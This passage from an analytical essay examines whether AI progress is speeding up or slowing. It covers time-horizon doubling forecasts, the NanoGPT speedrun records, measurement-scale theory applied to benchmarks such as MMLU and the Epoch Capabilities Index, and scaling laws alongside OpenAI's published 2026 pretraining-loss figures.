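In some prominent forecasts, each step is a doubling of METR's time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used these steps in *Timelines Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 project, to estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

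Lifland and Jurkovic thought each doubling might take the same time as the last, 10 per cent less or 10 per cent more. Lifland gave these possibilities probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 per cent, and Jurkovic gave them 50, 40 and 10. Both left out any speedup from AI's help with research, which the forecast handled separately.

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total is 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months. This infinite series adds up to 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take the same time as ten doublings at a constant 4 months each.

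If each doubling takes 10 per cent more time, *n* doublings take 40 × (1.1^*n* − 1) months. After *t* months, the time horizon has grown by a factor of

(1 + t/40)^7.27

This is polynomial growth, which is slower than exponential growth but has no ceiling. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes in each case.

| Each doubling takes | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
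|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 10 | 415 | 3.8 million | infinite after 40 months | – |
| the same time | 8 | 64 | 512 | 33,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 10% more time | 6.7 | 31 | 106 | 780 | 24,000 |

Even in the last row, an AI that started with a one-hour horizon would reach about 12 working years within a decade. Doublings per year fall from 2.8 in the first year to 0.8 in the tenth, but the hours added each year keep rising.

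The height of the goal also matters more in some of the three cases than in others. Jurkovic's median guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland's was 10 years. They started from a 15-minute horizon, so those goals are about ten and sixteen doublings away. The lower goal takes 26 months and the higher one 33 if doublings get faster, 40 and 64 months if the trend is steady, and 64 and 144 months if doublings get slower. People who expect doublings to get faster therefore don't need to be precise about the goal, but for people who expect them to get slower, it may matter more than anything else.

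### Why forecasters disagree about the ratio

Lifland and Jurkovic argued that, for people, moving from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller jump than moving from one-day to two-day projects. They were unsure whether this would carry over to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do. They also cited a faster recent trend in the measured horizons, but it rested on few data points.

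The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, is based on a more theoretical argument. Eventually some AI system will outperform people on tasks of every length, so its horizon will be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so at some point the horizon must start doubling faster.

In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site, a physicist called such trends "unphysical". The physicist argued that even a superintelligence would be a finite system, so its horizon might pass 1,000 and then 10,000 years without ever becoming infinite. The AI Futures Project replied that exponential trends are indeed more common in general, but that this trend is an exception.

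Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. Its horizon, the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing, is then about 69 hours. If it learns to catch and repair half of its mistakes, the horizon doubles to 139 hours. Repairing 75 per cent doubles it again, and repairing 87.5 per cent doubles it a third time. Each doubling requires the repair rate to rise by half as many percentage points as the one before, and an AI that repaired every mistake could handle a task of any length.

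*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this reasoning to software engineering (SWE). When an AI can easily check its own work, it can keep finding and fixing its errors, and Redwood thinks doublings on such tasks are already getting easier. On many other tasks, AIs have trouble recognising their mistakes.

The argument depends on how hard the last few mistakes are to remove. If the share of repaired mistakes rises by a steady number of percentage points a year, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. If halving the remaining mistakes takes the same effort every time, the horizon grows only exponentially, and if each halving takes more effort than the last, it grows more slowly still. Even if an infinite horizon is possible in principle, that does not show that the doublings are speeding up now.

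The 2025 model also separates the resources each doubling requires from the rate at which those resources are supplied. The AI 2027 version partly mixed the two by measuring each doubling in months. The 2025 model measures doublings in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so making software twice as efficient counts as doubling the compute. In this model, doublings can get easier even as progress slows in calendar time, because the supply of chips or researchers is growing more slowly.

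The AI 2027 model also included an assumption its developers hadn't noticed, that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In May 2025 Lifland corrected this so that each doubling of total research effort gives the same amount of progress, which means each step takes more effort than the last. The correction moved the median forecast in the time-horizon version 13 months later.

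Suppose a laboratory's total research effort doubles every year, giving one doubling of efficiency a year. AI then makes all its future work twice as productive. Under the corrected rule, the laboratory gets 1.6 doublings in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 1.1 in the third, and the pace then falls back towards one a year. The boost is permanent, but it brings later progress forward by only one year in total.

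In the newer model's median case, steps also get harder after AI has completely taken over AI research. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first took 6 months, all of them would fit into 20 months. In the newer model, the median ratio is 1.2, counting only improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. At that ratio, with the same 6-month start, ten doublings would take 13 years. But the results vary widely, and doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations. Growing computing power also adds further progress in all of the simulations.

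### How much depends on one number

The ratio between one time-horizon doubling and the next can change a forecast by many years. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, found that changing only the trend from speeding up to steady delayed the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, by five years to 2034. METR found that plausible values of the ratio could move the date from 2028 to 2049. It considered the time horizon too poorly defined to determine the ratio precisely, and expected direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research to narrow the range much more.

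A year or so of data also isn't enough to tell whether doublings are speeding up. In the table above, the horizon grows 10-fold in the first year if they speed up and 8-fold if they don't. But nobody knows the initial doubling time exactly, and a steady doubling time of 3.5 months would give 11-fold growth. A forecaster could easily confuse that steady trend with the accelerating one, yet after two years the horizon would have grown 116-fold on the steady trend and 415-fold on the accelerating one.

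Further measurements would help, but Kokotajlo worried that METR might have to stop making them by 2027, since longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. He also doubted that the faster trend since 2024 was evidence that doublings were getting easier. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and a temporary surge in spending on reinforcement learning could explain all of the acceleration.

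Forecasts built this way also move when other guesses change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of newly tested models and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the required horizon from three years to one. This removed about 1.6 doublings, which would have taken about six months at a steady pace of one every 4 months. A later update from the project shortened the forecasts slightly again.

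### The NanoGPT speedrun

The step-by-step models so far mostly assume how much effort each step takes. The NanoGPT speedrun provides a list of real steps. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) examined every record from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that time, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about five halvings.

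Each record cut the time by a little over 4 per cent on average, but the steps were very uneven. The twelfth record gave a 30 per cent speedup. The steps also got smaller. By record 58, around the start of 2026, the speedup had reached about 25-fold, with an average cut of 5.4 per cent per record. The remaining 19 records cut the time by an average of 1.2 per cent each.

But the records also came more often, from about one every ten days for the first 58 to more than twice that rate for the last 19. This was not enough to keep the percentage rate of improvement from falling, from about 18 per cent a month to roughly 10. But the number of training runs that fit into an hour grew faster, from fewer than two extra runs a month to about three or more. The speedrun therefore resembled the spring with moderate feedback, slowing in percentage terms while its absolute gains grew.

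METR also used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by the depth and origin of their ideas, so the categories involve some judgement. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adapting a known technique, together gave a 21-fold speedup. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6.

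The order in which the ideas appeared partly supports the view that easy improvements run out. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an idea invented in the speedrun, compared with a third of the later records. Contributors used up many of the ideas they could borrow and then had to invent more of their own.

The ranking was far from strict, though. The one early invention was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, which came with the third record. Developers later used it in large models such as Kimi K2. Some easy gains also went unnoticed for a long time. An AI system called Station found that the training program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

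New steps also came from outside the contest. The twelfth record came mostly from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library. The switch took the contestants little effort because other people had already done the hard work. A model with a fixed series of steps cannot account for such outside advances, but a laboratory that can draw on a whole field's research will keep benefiting from them.

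The record list does not show how much effort each step took. It leaves out failed attempts, and nobody knows how many hours or how much computing went into most of the successful ones. If the number of contestants grew, each improvement could have become much harder to find even as the records came more often. The model is also tiny by current standards, so some of the tricks may not work on larger ones.

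AI agents could eventually supply the missing cost data. Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. All four involved shallow or moderate ideas, although recent human records looked similar. In a later paper, METR (2026) cautioned that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort, partly because people mostly report the successes. In its speedrun analysis, METR had suggested a more controlled approach, in which agents start from a chosen record and researchers see how far they get. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", which compares the cost of progress by AI agents with that of progress by people. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, early results on the speedrun were underwhelming, though newer models might do better.

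## What counts as an equal step of capability

The argument that each step is harder than the last assumes that steps of capability are comparable. Anyone can check this for a spring with a ruler, but for AI, whether the steps are comparable depends on the kind of scale used to measure them.

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing information. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale of hardness ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On an *interval* scale, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 20 °C is as large as a rise from 20 to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so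 "twice as long" means the same in inches and in centimetres.

Ranks are easy to mistake for amounts. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) points out that corundum is one step above topaz on the Mohs scale and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

We can say that progress is slowing only if we can compare the sizes of two gains, which requires at least an interval scale. Suppose a room warms from 10 to 20 °C in one hour and to 28 °C in the next. In Fahrenheit, it warms from 50 to 68 and then to 82.4 degrees. The second gain is four-fifths of the first on both scales, so the warming has slowed. Growth rates, however, are meaningful only on a ratio scale. Here the growth rate falls from 100 to 40 per cent in Celsius but from 36 to 21 per cent in Fahrenheit.

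An ordinal scale only ranks AI models, so we can't use it to tell whether progress is slowing. For example, if we scored each record-setting model by its release date in years, the scale would rank those models correctly, but progress would always be exactly one unit a year.

### The same spring on two scales

The constant-power spring stretches more and more slowly, reaching one, two and three steps after one, four and nine years. But its stored energy rises by 1 unit every year, and the square of that energy accelerates, gaining 1, 3 and 5 units in the first three years.

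Stevens gives a test for such cases: if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values, it is not even an interval scale. Squaring the numbers on a ruler would ruin it, so extension passes the test, as does energy. They are different quantities, and the extension slows while the energy doesn't. People who ask about AI usually want to know about a single quantity, capability, and have no independent way to tell whether a given measure is more like the extension or the energy.

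OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described AI progress on two such scales. Brock quotes him as saying that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On that scale, returns diminish steeply. But Altman also claimed that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If so, value could eventually grow faster than the resources.

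### Tests with a ceiling

Most measures of AI start from test scores, and tests have a floor and a ceiling. A common way to model a score is the S-shaped *logistic* curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^−(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the difficulty of the test. When they are equal, the score is 50 per cent. If capability starts two units below the difficulty and rises by one unit a year, the yearly scores are 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. The gains are 15, 23, 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. Progress appears to speed up over the first few scores and slow down over the last few, although capability rises by the same amount every year.

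Real tests behave in much the same way. In data from Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1 per cent on the much harder OTIS Mock AIME. Later models could therefore gain at most 8 points on GSM8K, however much they improved. On the harder test, GPT-5 scored 87 per cent in August 2025.

### A slowdown on MMLU

A benchmark's maximum score can affect an argument about diminishing returns. El Louadi (2025) reports in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi concludes that returns are diminishing and that this counts against an intelligence explosion.

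By 2025, however, another gain of 16.1 points was impossible. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* (Thompson, 2024) lists a top score of 92.3 per cent for early 2025. If the 2025 gain ended there, it started at 88.7 per cent, and adding 16.1 points would have put the score at almost 105 per cent.

The practical ceiling is also below 100 per cent, because some questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions. They found unclear questions, wrong answer keys and questions with several right answers, and estimated that 6.49 per cent of all MMLU questions contain errors. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score about 93.5 per cent.

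A model may exceed this limit by matching a wrong answer key, either by luck or because it has memorised the test. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better, which may indicate memorisation.

The table compares the two gains on four scales. It assumes that the best score rose from 44 to 60.1 per cent in 2021, which is roughly what models scored at the time. The last two rows use the logistic curve, adjusted for the 25 per cent a model would get by guessing among four options.

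| Scale | Gain in 2021 | Gain in 2025 | 2025 gain relative to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16.1 | 3.6 | 22% |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 29% | 32% | 111% |
| Logistic capability, ceiling at 100% | 0.95 | 0.44 | 46% |
| Logistic capability, ceiling at 93.5% | 1.01 | 1.44 | 143% |

The logistic curve also lets us separate the effect of the ceiling from any real slowing. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, the same rise in capability as in 2021 would have added 6.5 points in 2025. The flattening of the curve accounts for 9.6 points of the 12.5-point fall in the yearly gain, and the other 2.9 points may be real slowing. If the ceiling is 93.5 per cent, the same rise in capability would have added 3 points, less than the actual 3.6, so the flattening accounts for the whole fall.

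The result depends heavily on the exact ceiling. If it were 95 per cent, the 2025 gain in capability would be about 9 per cent smaller than the 2021 gain, instead of 43 per cent larger. MMLU scores this close to the ceiling can't show whether progress had slowed.

El Louadi's claim about returns to spending holds up better. If we match the $52 billion with the 2021 gain, the gain per dollar falls on all four scales, by a factor of 3 to 21. But the spending figures, from PitchBook, CB Insights and McKinsey, cover investment across the industry. Companies spend that money on many things besides raising test scores, so the figures are a poor measure of what the extra MMLU points cost.

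By contrast, scores on a harder test rose rapidly over the same period. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, the model o1 scored 9 per cent in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress accelerated, because scores near the floor of a test climb slowly at first and then faster, even when capability rises steadily.

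### Ratings, prediction error and hours

Some critics argue that floors and ceilings are only part of the problem, and that AI capability has no good vertical axis at all. The LessWrong post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes a typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks. The designer decides how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, and this choice stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If a model suddenly solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 problems, its mathematical ability may have improved broadly, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required.

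Head-to-head ratings avoid the ceiling by comparing models with each other. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 for any two players. Odds have a true zero, so it makes sense to call one twice another, but they measure how often a model wins rather than by how much. A coding model that wins 999 contests out of 1,000 may write code that is only slightly, though reliably, better.

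One reader of the Y-axis post proposed rating models by treating every benchmark as a contest between each pair of models, but acknowledged that this ignores the size of each win. A model that scored 1 point higher than its rival on every benchmark would get the same result as one that scored 40 points higher.

Pretraining loss also has a natural unit, but equal falls in loss don't necessarily bring equal gains in what a model can do. Similarly, learning a thousand more words helps a person who knows 2,000 far more than one who knows 30,000.

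Even loss has two common forms. Researchers often convert it to *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely word fragments the model is choosing among. When loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 and then to 1.8, perplexity falls by 0.70 and then by 0.64, so progress is steady when measured by loss but slowing when measured by perplexity.

The time horizon is measured in hours and has a true zero, so it is a ratio scale for task length, but using it as one for capability has odd consequences. METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Any upgrade that more than doubled the horizon would likewise exceed all the progress before it.

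Part of the exponential trend may come from how the time people need for a task grows with its difficulty. If each step in difficulty doubles the time a skilled person needs, an AI that masters one more step every few months will double its time horizon every few months, even though its skill rises in equal steps.

The horizon also depends on which people do the timed work. METR found that its own staff were roughly ten times as fast as outside engineers on some tasks from METR's own code. If everyone METR timed had been twice as fast, all the horizons would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

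### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to get round the limits of single tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They model the score of each AI model on each benchmark with a version of the logistic curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A program finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best match the known scores. The original analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has since raised the number of benchmarks to 41.

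This method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50 per cent on the easy test, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88 per cent on it, so its capability is 2. B also scores 27 per cent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be 3. If model C never took the easy test but scores 73 per cent on the hard one, its capability is 4.

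The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, the ECI, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model with an ECI of 150 is therefore not 15 per cent more capable than one with 130.

A more important assumption behind the spacing between models is that all benchmarks follow the same shape of curve and differ only in difficulty and slope. If the hard test in the example had a slope of 2, model C would be at 3 instead of 4, and its lead over model B would be half as large. The program can estimate the slopes from the data only because the shape of the curve is assumed.

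The data are not enough to determine what that shape is. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve, explaining 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores compared with 86.4. On the S-shaped curve, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88, but on the straight line it represents about one and a half times the gain.

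The estimated rate of progress doesn't depend much on which benchmarks go into the index. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly left out a random selection of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when they used all of them. The assumption that one number can describe a model is less secure. Claude models, for example, did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

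Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But when Ho and colleagues included older models, they measured a gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.6 times as large as the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though many people found the earlier gain more impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later gain less noticeable, and they warn that data on early models are sparse. Either explanation could be right, and no independent measure of impressiveness exists to check them against.

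For the same models, linear growth in ECI also corresponds to exponential growth in task length. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points matched roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 thus represent four doublings, or tasks about 16 times as long.

### When two measures agree

ECI and the time horizon both suggest that progress sped up in 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that ECI has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Critics point out that both measures could contain the same distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a speedup.

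Benchmark designers choose tasks that distinguish between current models, and developers train models to do well on the kinds of task in benchmarks. Many newer tests involve several steps of reasoning, which can magnify small differences between models. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes a ten-step task 35 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes it 60 per cent of the time. A difference of 5 points on single steps becomes 25 points on the whole task.

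METR's task set also combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and METR fits a single logistic curve to each model's results. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply than the curve allows, steady progress will seem to speed up once models reach them. If ECI had a similar error, both measures would bend upwards at about the same time.

Epoch AI's data suggest that scores can rise faster with capability on newer tests. On GSM8K, released in 2021, scores rose from 17 per cent for Llama 2-7B to 90 per cent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a model 24 ECI points higher. On OTIS Mock AIME, released in late 2024, they rose from 7 to 87 per cent over only 14 points. ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so the distortion would arise only if the curves also differed in shape. METR fits a single curve to each model, so its time horizon is more vulnerable to the distortion.

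The criticism weakens the evidence for an acceleration but doesn't show that there wasn't one. Epoch AI could test the criticism by estimating each model's capability only from benchmarks older than the model. Ho and colleagues' method of detecting accelerations also gave false alarms 38 per cent of the time, on average, when they tried it on artificial data that contained no acceleration.

### Which claims survive a change of scale

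Brock extends an objection that the psychologist Joel Michell made to intelligence testing: psychologists assigned numbers to mental abilities without first showing that those abilities come in amounts. Scales can improve, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention later methods that represent hardness on ratio scales, which the scratch test could not do. Stevens saw little use in banning averages of ordinal data, because such averages often lead to fruitful results, but he urged caution about conclusions drawn from them.

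Until AI has a better scale, people can measure the things they care about, each in its own units. The Y-axis post is more favorable to time horizons, the profits of AI agents and studies of how much faster people work with AI. Brock objects to defining intelligence by money, since a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers pay. That is a good objection to money as a measure of intelligence, but a hospital can estimate whether AI will save it more money next year than this year without a theory of intelligence.

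The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* gives a general rule, that science is mainly interested in what stays the same when the scale changes. Applied to AI, the rule separates claims that need only an agreed ranking of models from those that need more:

| Claim about AI | What the capability scale must provide |
|---|---|
| This year's best model is better than last year's | order |
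| Progress has stopped completely | order |
| Reaching last year's level now costs half as much | order |
| This year's gain was smaller than last year's | equal intervals |
| Each step takes more work than the last | equal intervals |
| Capability has doubled, or grew by 40 per cent | equal intervals and a true zero |

Changing the scale can turn a slowdown into an acceleration, but a complete halt remains a halt on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. Forecasts of when models will reach a particular level also remain valid when the scale changes. One reader of the Y-axis post suggested that a trend might stay straight even if someone had warped the scale to make it straight. Such a trend could still help predict when models will pass a given level, but it would not show that capability had grown steadily.

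The premise that each step takes more work than the last needs a stated unit, because the choice of unit can change whether it is true. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If going from one hour to two takes 1 unit of work, going from two hours to four takes 1.5 units, and going from four to eight takes 2.25. Each doubling takes more work than the last, but the work per extra hour falls from 1 unit to 0.75 and then to 0.56.

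## What more computing power buys

For pretraining loss, researchers have worked out in detail how much input each gain takes. They summarise it in a formula known as a *scaling law*:

L = E + a × C^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute used in training. *E* is the error that would remain however good the model became, because nobody can predict every word of an unseen text. The rest, *a* × *C*^(−α), is the reducible loss. It shrinks as compute grows, and the exponent α sets how quickly.

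In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published influential scaling laws for language models. They trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell as a power law when they increased data, compute or model size. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold increase. For compute, the exponent was about 0.05.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the earlier guidance on how to divide compute between model size and training text. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group found that size and text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher but trained on over four times as much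 text. Chinchilla used about the same compute and performed clearly better.

With α at 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, times as much compute, which is about a million times as much. If each year developers use four times as much computing power and better algorithms make it 2.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows tenfold annually. At that rate, the reducible loss falls by about 11 per cent a year and halves in six years.

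| Year | Effective compute | Reducible loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The loss falls by the same percentage each year, so each year's reduction is smaller than the last. To cut the loss by 0.1 every year, developers would have to increase effective compute 8-fold in the first year, 38-fold in the fifth and a million-fold in the ninth.

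Resistance rises far more steeply in AI training than in a spring. Doubling a spring's stretch doubles the work needed for the next small stretch, while halving the reducible loss multiplies the compute needed for the next small reduction by about two million. A laboratory that saved the same budget each year for ten years and spent it all on one training run would cut the reducible loss by only 11 per cent, compared with a run on one year's budget. Ten years of work at a constant rate would stretch a spring 3.2 times as far as one year's work.

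The exponent depends on the floor assumed for the loss, and the 2020 formula for compute had no floor. Hoffmann's group estimated a floor of 1.69 for their own text, and their formula implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the loss above it. Halving the loss above the floor takes roughly 90 times as much compute, rather than a million times as much. This is still much worse than a spring, which needs four times the work to double its extension. No amount of compute would bring the total loss below 1.69.

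Toby Ord uses the term "scaling paradox" for the contrast between these poor returns and the apparent success of scaling. The regularity of the scaling laws impressed researchers, but with an exponent of 0.05, the compute required rises as the twentieth power of the accuracy (one divided by the loss). Yet each generation of models seemed much better than the last, partly because developers increased compute so quickly. A small fall in loss can also make a large difference to what a model can do.

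### When returns fall short of the law

People who say that scaling has diminishing returns may only be describing the law itself. The pseudonymous writer gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, argues that returns to scaling have always diminished, so the phrase should mean results worse than the known power laws predict. With α at 0.05, the law predicts that ten times as much compute will cut the reducible loss by 11 per cent, so a cut of only 5 per cent would count as diminishing returns in gwern's sense.

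People who say that pretraining has stalled may mean that developers have stopped increasing the compute they use for it, or that lower loss no longer makes models much more useful. The scaling law could still hold in either case.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how hard it is to establish a shortfall. Many people found the model disappointing, and as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts, it seemed to confirm headlines from the previous autumn that scaling was dead. OpenAI had trained it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) puts GPT-4's loss on the company's main test at about 0.91, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) puts GPT-4.5's at 0.876.

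The loss therefore fell by 0.034. With α at 0.05, this matches the law if the floor is about 0.6. A lower floor would mean that GPT-4.5 did worse than the law predicts, because more of GPT-4's loss was reducible, and a higher floor would mean that it did better. OpenAI does not know where the floor is, so even with both losses published, nobody can be certain whether returns had fallen below what the law predicts.

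### The fall in loss during 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these figures because he wants developers to use loss to agree on limits to AI development. The company tested each base model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

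The loss then dropped quickly. According to 机器之心, it was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November 2026. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss was equivalent to an average choice among 2.7 equally likely word fragments, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to a choice among 2.1.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses against the models' release dates. Leaving out the unreleased model, they fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would have fallen by 0.017 in the nine months after the break, instead of 0.117.

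The multiple is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the steeper line covers less than a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

It is also the opposite of what a scaling law predicts when effective compute grows at a steady percentage rate, since each year's fall in loss should then be smaller than the last. If α is 0.05 and the floor is zero, the new trend's fall of 0.117 from a starting loss of 0.88 corresponds to 17 times as much effective compute in nine months. The slower trend before the break corresponds to growth of only about 1.6-fold a year.

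With a floor of 0.6, the same fall would require effective compute to grow about 50,000-fold in nine months, which isn't plausible. So the floor is probably lower, or the exponent is larger, or new methods changed the law. In either of the first two cases, GPT-4.5 would have performed worse than the law predicted. Growth of 1.6-fold a year would also have been very slow for a leading laboratory, so both the flat years and the steep ones need explaining.

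*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, attributes both to a backlog of research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then solved the problem, applied the accumulated research at once, and used spare computing power for a few progressively larger training runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's estimate, OpenAI had another five or six months before GPT-6.2, and the largest training runs take only three or four.

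gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. OpenAI gives a similar one, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and only in smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. The backlog seems the best explanation for most of the drop so far, partly because it also accounts for the flat years.

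If the steep fall in loss since February came from clearing a backlog, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.057 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.761, the loss would reach 0.70 in about 13 months at the average rate, but in less than five months at the rate since February. A backlog can be cleared only once, so another year of falls as steep as in 2026 would be strong evidence that something else is speeding up pretraining.

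The measurements may also distort the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 fragments instead of 1,100, a model that predicts the whole file equally well will have a 10 per cent higher loss per fragment. This could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI has little held-out text to test on.

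Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, about equal to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that losses well below GPT-4's are not limited to OpenAI's models.

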